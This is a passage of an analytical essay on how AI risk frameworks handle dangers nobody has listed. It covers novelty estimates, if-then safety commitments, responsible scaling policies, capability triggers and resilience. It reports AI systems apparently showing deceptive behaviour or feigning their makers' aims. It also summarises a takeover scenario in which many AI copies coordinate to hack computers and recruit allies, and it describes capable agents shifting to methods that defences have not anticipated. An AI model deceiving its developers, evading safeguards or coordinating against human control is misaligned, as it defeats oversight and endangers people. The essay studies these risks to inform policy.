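Such an intruder may also prefer methods the company hasn't listed, because the company has prepared for the ones it has. Suppose a listed method now works 10% of the time and an unlisted one works 80% of the time. An intruder who wants to succeed will use an unlisted method whenever she knows one. If there is a 60% chance that she does, a successful attempt will use an unlisted method about 92% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.1 is 0.04. The company can't work out the 60% from its records, and improving its defences against the listed methods gives her more reason to avoid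 them.

The estimate could also be too high, because a more capable agent isn't necessarily more original. An AI system that learned mostly from records of what people do might nearly always use familiar methods, even if it could find others.

The company could get a better estimate by testing the agent itself. If it ran one AI system 200 times under the same conditions and 30 kinds of behaviour each appeared exactly once, 15% (30/200) would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next run would show a kind not seen before. The estimate would no longer be reasonable if the system changed or behaved differently outside tests.

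People also have to recognise a new kind of behaviour when they see it. Anyone who judged Layzell's ten oscillators only by their output would have missed that they worked in an unfamiliar way, so a Good–Turing estimate based on those results would have been too low.

### The argument from history

Yudkowsky's comparison of the tenth century with the twentieth could be repeated for most centuries since the tenth, so it would be surprising if our list of options were the first complete one. This argument assumes only that we are in roughly the same position as earlier generations, not that the next case will resemble the last one in detail.

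The philosopher Kyle Stanford applies a more careful version of the argument to scientific theories. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of later theories that the evidence at the time supported about as well as their own. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

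One of Stanford's examples is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin didn't consider that parents and children might resemble each other because the same inherited material shapes both. He could have thought of this without any later experiment, so he wasn't merely short of data. Scientists who rule out only the rival theories they have thought of are like the people who saw a shortened fault tree, except that nobody has the full tree.

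Theories aren't options, though. Some new theories make little difference to what anyone can do, and new options such as the rod through the letterbox need no new theory. Stanford's cases are evidence that experts overlook possibilities, but we can't infer from them how many of those possibilities an agent could use.

The reply that today's physics is better tested is a good one where we want a bound. A new theory has to agree with the old one's successful predictions, so limits that people have tested under ordinary conditions will probably survive. For example, Einstein's physics replaced Newton's, but a crane that was too weak to lift a load according to Newton is still too weak. The tenth-century householder had no tested theory of heat.

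Knowing the laws of physics helps much less when we want a complete list of options, because people keep finding new options that need no new laws. Criminals can now lock a hospital's computers from another continent and demand payment to unlock them. This relies on no law of physics that was unknown in 1950, but nobody then would have put it on a list of ways to rob a hospital.

A second reply is that most scientific work is recent. If the amount of work done each year doubles every 20 years, about half of all scientific work was done in the last 20 years. That would make the tenth century a poor guide to how much we are missing, because people had barely begun to look. But this could also mean that people are finding new options faster than ever. The reply would be stronger if discoveries were becoming rarer.

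We can conclude from the historical argument that our list of what is possible very likely has gaps, but not that a particular domain has one or that a particular agent could find it. Millions of people also took many generations of experiments to discover the twentieth century's options, and an agent that had to run the same experiments might need a long time too.

### Putting a number on "something else"

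Someone making a decision may still need a probability for the residual option. Yudkowsky's 1/3 isn't suitable, because it also covers unpredicted choices. Her own first guess is likely to be too low, judging by the parking and fault-tree experiments. But she can't just adjust it by the size of the error in those experiments, because that depended on which branches the researchers had removed.

The customer in the contract dispute can ask what probability would change her decision instead of choosing a figure. Suppose the measure that cuts the 8-unit loss to 4 costs the same as a 20-unit cap on all losses, and she can afford only one. If the supplier keeps to the list, the four courses are equally likely, so the measure reduces her average loss from 4.5 units to 3.5.

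Let *p* be the probability of an unlisted course and *L* the loss it would cause without a cap. With the measure, her expected loss is 3.5(1 − *p*) + *Lp*. With the cap, it is 4.5(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, as long as *L* is more than 20. The cap is better if *p* is above 1/(*L* − 19).

| Loss from the unlisted course | The cap is better if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 30 units | 9.1% |
| 100 units | 1.2% |
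| 1,000 units | 0.1% |

She can often make this comparison without knowing *p* precisely. If an unlisted course would mean a loss of 100 units and she thinks its probability is between 2% and 40%, she should choose the cap, whatever the exact figure is.

She should make the range wider than feels natural. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside 2% of these ranges, but it fell outside 20–50% of them. Experts can be just as overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

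A wider range may not settle the question. If the customer's range is 0.5% to 5%, the measure is better by about 0.6 units at 0.5%, and the cap is better by about 3 units at 5%. She could pick the cap because its worst expected loss is smaller, but that cautious choice doesn't mean the cap has the lower expected loss.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on unawareness, argues that such comparisons can be *indeterminate*. If one choice is better on some plausible figures and worse on others, and any way of picking between the figures is arbitrary, then neither choice is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a small discount on the cap would make the cap the better choice. But a discount of 0.1 units would still leave the measure ahead at 0.5% and behind at 5%.

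DiGiovanni mainly addresses altruists who want to do the most good, counting every effect on everyone for the rest of time. They may be unaware of the most important effects, or aware of them only in very coarse terms. His example is work to stop AI systems from taking control from humanity. It might succeed, but it might also make AI companies complacent or speed up a dangerous race. He concludes that, from this impartial point of view, such work may be neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

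The standard objection is that unawareness is just more uncertainty, so people can make a best guess and calculate expected values as usual. DiGiovanni cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill for this view. He replies that expected values make sense when we can describe the outcomes and say how good each would be. He thinks a best guess about outcomes nobody has described needs further justification, and he doubts there is any.

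Others say that unknown good and bad effects should roughly cancel out, but he argues that we have no good reason to expect this. Another suggestion is that people can rely on strategies that have worked before. In an essay, he and Jesse Clifton argue that a strategy's good record is relevant only if the new problem resembles the old ones in the ways that made the strategy work. A Good–Turing estimate has much the same difficulty with a new kind of agent.

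Another objection is that people cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that people can decide for other reasons, such as their duties to those close to them. Critics may also worry that his argument leads to scepticism about every decision. He accepts that people can often choose well when their goals are local and the domain is familiar, such as when buying a present for an old friend.

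The customer's problem is more like buying the present than improving the whole future, because she cares about one kind of loss. If an unlisted course would lose her 100 units, she only needs to know whether its probability is above 1.2%. Records of past disputes with the same lawyers could help her decide. If a far more capable firm took over the case, those records would help much less, and her range for the probability might become too wide to settle the question.

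## What the distinction changes for safety commitments with triggers

AI developers face the customer's problem on a larger scale. They don't know how likely a future system is to do something nobody has listed, but they have to start early on some precautions because those take years to build. Several have made *if-then commitments*, promises to take stated measures if a system reaches a trigger, usually a level of capability.

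In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky worked on this idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and explains it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People can agree to such a commitment even if they disagree about when the danger will arrive. Those who expect the danger soon think the protections will start soon, and anyone who expects it late or never thinks the developer will have to do little more than some testing.

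By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### One trigger and two surprises

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice would give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.

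In an ideal test, some non-experts would try to make a weapon with the model's help and others would try without it. Nobody would run this experiment, but it shows how a trigger can work despite strategy-level surprise. The researchers would only have to count the successes in each group, not predict which weapon the model would recommend or how it would divide up the work. Secure storage doesn't depend on such a prediction either, since a thief who can't get the weights can't use any plan the model might have produced.

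The tests that researchers can run depend more on a list. They may ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, or have a human expert play the part of the AI and then turn the conversation into test questions. If a model does badly on questions much easier than the real job, it probably can't do the job. But this assumes that the job requires the knowledge the questions cover. A model that had found a route no expert knew might do badly on the questions and still be able to help, so the tests can miss an option even when the hazard is on the list.

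If the hazard itself is missing from the commitment, the developer won't test for it. Suppose the developer also offers the model as an assistant that controls the heating in a million homes. If the model switched on a 2-kilowatt heater in every home at once, demand would jump by 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and a region might lose power. The developer's weapons tests correctly show that the model is no use for making weapons, so the developer fully keeps its promise without doing anything about the heaters.

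Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may include some "that no one has thought of yet", but he argues that different threats often call for similar protections, so secure weights would probably help against unforeseen threats too. That seems right for theft, but the heating assistant does its damage through its normal connections. A protection that waits for a trigger can also come too late, unlike one that is always in place. If the developer secures the weights only once the weapons trigger is met, a thief who finds an unlisted use for an earlier model will meet no extra security.

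### What the frameworks say about unlisted risks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Its four thresholds cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic says the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and is meant to focus on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most.

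Anthropic can assess threats the policy doesn't list without changing the policy. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers at least the listed threats and gives its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose any revisions to it, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for weapons development in March 2025, and it has revised both areas since. The policy's changelog lists no new category that came from a surprise in testing. In 2024, the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and instead required its staff to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This requirement helps with unforeseen routes to a listed danger, but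 it doesn't cover dangers that have no threshold.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a separate claim headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this claim openly is useful because critics can then look for threats that were left out. The parking experiments suggest that people who write a list are poor judges of its gaps, so outsiders should check for them.

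In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". The April 2025 version separates *tracked* categories, which have thresholds, from *research* categories, which OpenAI studies but which don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. One criterion is that the risk is measurable. This is sensible for a trigger, but it excludes any option that nobody would recognise, since nobody could design a test for it.

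Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works backwards from foreseeable paths to severe harm, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, starting from broad types of harm such as damage to public health or safety. A company that asked how its heating assistant could endanger public safety might well think of a blackout. Of these texts, the Code most clearly requires companies to look beyond the list, though they can still find only the risks that people can think of.

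The promises have also become looser. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people.

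The recommendations ask developers for a strong argument that a model won't cause certain catastrophic harms. The argument has to cover unforeseen routes to those harms, which a developer could ignore if its model only had to pass a fixed test. But if no outsider has the authority to reject the argument, the developer decides whether it is good enough.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that whoever approves a system should also record what they don't understand about it and whether that matters. This record is more informative than the entry "something else" because it shows where the gaps in understanding are. The researchers tried their method on two scenarios but haven't yet tested how well real decision-makers understand the systems they approve.

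### Named threats, general capability and observed harm

A trigger tied to a named threat can work before anyone gets hurt. Karnofsky recommends leaving a margin, so that the developer acts when a model seems close to the dangerous capability. This margin causes false alarms. Suppose 5 out of 100 models could help someone make a weapon, and an easy test flags all 5 along with 19 of the other 95. The developer then restricts 24 models, 19 of them unnecessarily. If one of the 95 has an unlisted dangerous capability that is unrelated to the test, there is a one in five chance that the test happens to flag that model.

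Karnofsky (2024) followed his first paper with another on candidate triggers for a wider range of threats. More triggers would cover more of the known threats, but someone has to think of a threat before anyone can write a trigger for it.

A trigger tied to general capability doesn't need a list of threats. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest example. The company reasons that faster AI research could make all the listed threats, and others, develop very quickly. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

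- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
- The pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

A doubled pace means two years' progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81.

This threshold has proved hard to apply in time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of it. Anthropic chose to publish sabotage risk reports for all its most capable new models without waiting for a clear answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were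 low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed their early-warning threshold.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The trigger value of 2 is well inside that interval, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the pace has doubled.

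On 10 November, nearly 17 weeks after the date that METR's review covers, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, reports that in an earlier version of the same filing, the company admitted it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened.

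A general trigger can also fire when there is no particular danger to guard against. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In 2024, it decided that this capability justified further tests but not the stronger safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but it shows how hard it is to maintain a precaution against a threat nobody can identify.

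Other triggers depend on what systems have already done. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments people might have written in 2020, and suggests pausing if an AI system shows what looks like deceptive behaviour or pretends to share its makers' aims. It argues that AI models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list, so companies should pause. The phrase "what looks like" sets a low bar that a strange result in an artificial test could meet. The post also illustrates the opposite problem, that people get used to a warning sign and stop treating it as one.

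A trigger tied to actual harm is harder to dismiss. If developers had promised to stop and investigate after any blackout involving an AI system, the heating assistant would set off the trigger without having been listed in advance, but only after the first blackout and only if investigators traced the cause. Karnofsky thinks this kind of response suits risks that build up through many small incidents, but it doesn't help if the first incident is irreversible.

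| Trigger | Missing options it can cover | When it fires | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named threat | New routes to that threat, if the test measures results | Before the harm, given enough margin | A model passes easy tests but can't do the real job |
| General capability | Those that depend on the capability | Often uncertain, because the capability is hard to measure | A capable model poses little danger |
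| Observed harm | Those whose effects people notice and trace to AI | After at least one case | An AI system was present but didn't cause the accident |

### Making the list longer

In open-ended testing, people explore what a system can do without looking for one particular result. Under the EU's Code, evaluations should include some of this testing to find unexpected behaviour. This testing works well for finding overlooked options. If each tester independently has a 30% chance of noticing a certain danger, the chance that at least one notices it is 83% with five testers and 97% with ten.

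Testers with the same training will tend to miss the same things, so the real figures would be lower. Adding testers, like pooling lists, does little to reveal a danger that depends on facts none of them knows. Tests built from conversations with human experts can likewise include only the routes those experts know.

Reviewers from outside the company can find mistakes that insiders miss. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, with access to private data and staff. Its review raised doubts about whether a listed threshold had been crossed. That is valuable, but it is different from finding a threat missing from the list. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If experts can be surprised by something they set out to measure, they have probably also overlooked things they weren't measuring.

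The public can check only part of this work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions may be justified, but they leave fewer people able to notice something missing.

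Testers and reviewers are unlikely to find an option that they wouldn't recognise if they saw it. But a developer could make the lack of a full explanation, as with Layzell's oscillators, a trigger in itself. For example, it could promise that if outside specialists can't explain within a month how a system succeeded at a task, the system will get no further access to equipment, money or the public until they can.

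Such a trigger could respond to unrecognised options without anyone having to list them first, but it would also cause many false alarms. Many of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts might set it off, though an unexplained proof is rarely dangerous. The trigger would make more sense in rich domains where a system can act on the physical world. It would still miss any success that people wrongly thought they understood.

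### Are missing options the more dangerous kind?

The main reason to think so is that nobody can state the worst case, so a developer can't size its precautions as the customer did with her reserve of 8 units. Unlisted dangers also lack the tests, budgets and responsible people that listed ones tend to have, so the first sign of an unlisted danger may be the harm it causes.

But even the dangers already listed may be catastrophic. In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that AI systems could overcome humanity without being any cleverer than people. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against us, they could make money, break into computers, recruit human allies and acquire equipment. People already know about all these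 methods, so even a complete list wouldn't protect anyone who hadn't prepared for them.

One reply is that defenders can work against known methods by limiting who controls large amounts of computing power, watching for large unexplained payments and repairing known weaknesses in software. Another is that "break into computers" covers both attacks that security teams have rehearsed and attacks that none of them would recognise, so some of Karnofsky's familiar means could still involve option-level surprise. His argument shows that a catastrophe wouldn't require a missing option, but not that missing options add little to the danger.

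The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how much policy should depend on foreseeing dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They prefer measures that work across many possible futures, and they warn that restricting access to AI can create single points of failure. An electricity grid with enough fast reserve to cover a 2-gigawatt jump in demand would survive the heating assistant, a software fault, or a popular television programme that led many viewers to boil their kettles at once.

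On this view, a missing option is less frightening, because the operator doesn't need to know what caused the jump. But resilience also requires a list, because the operator has to know that the grid matters and how large a shock it should survive. If the assistant controlled three million homes, demand would jump by 6 gigawatts and the reserve would be too small. Still, it's much easier to list the things we must not lose than all the ways we could lose them.

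Resilience also assumes that people can recover. Reserves don't help if the first failure kills everyone or permanently takes away their control. And if AI capabilities improve twice as fast, people have less time to strengthen hospitals, grids and software. Narayanan and Kapoor think new technology spreads through society much more slowly than it improves in the laboratory. This eases the concern about speed where the danger depends on wide use, but less so where one system inside one company could do the damage.

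Whether the danger from listed or missing options deserves more attention may depend on how much people have already done about the listed ones. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% through listed options and 2% through missing ones. For the same price, a developer can either halve the risk from listed options or buy a general protection that cuts both risks by 30%. Halving the listed risk removes 5 percentage points, while the general protection removes 3.6. After two halvings, the listed risk is down to 2.5%. A third halving would remove only 1.25 points, while the general protection would remove 1.35.

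These figures are invented, and they assume that the 2% stays the same as the defences improve. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, but a capable agent, like the intruder, may respond to better defences by turning to unlisted options. The general protection could then become the better choice after the first halving.
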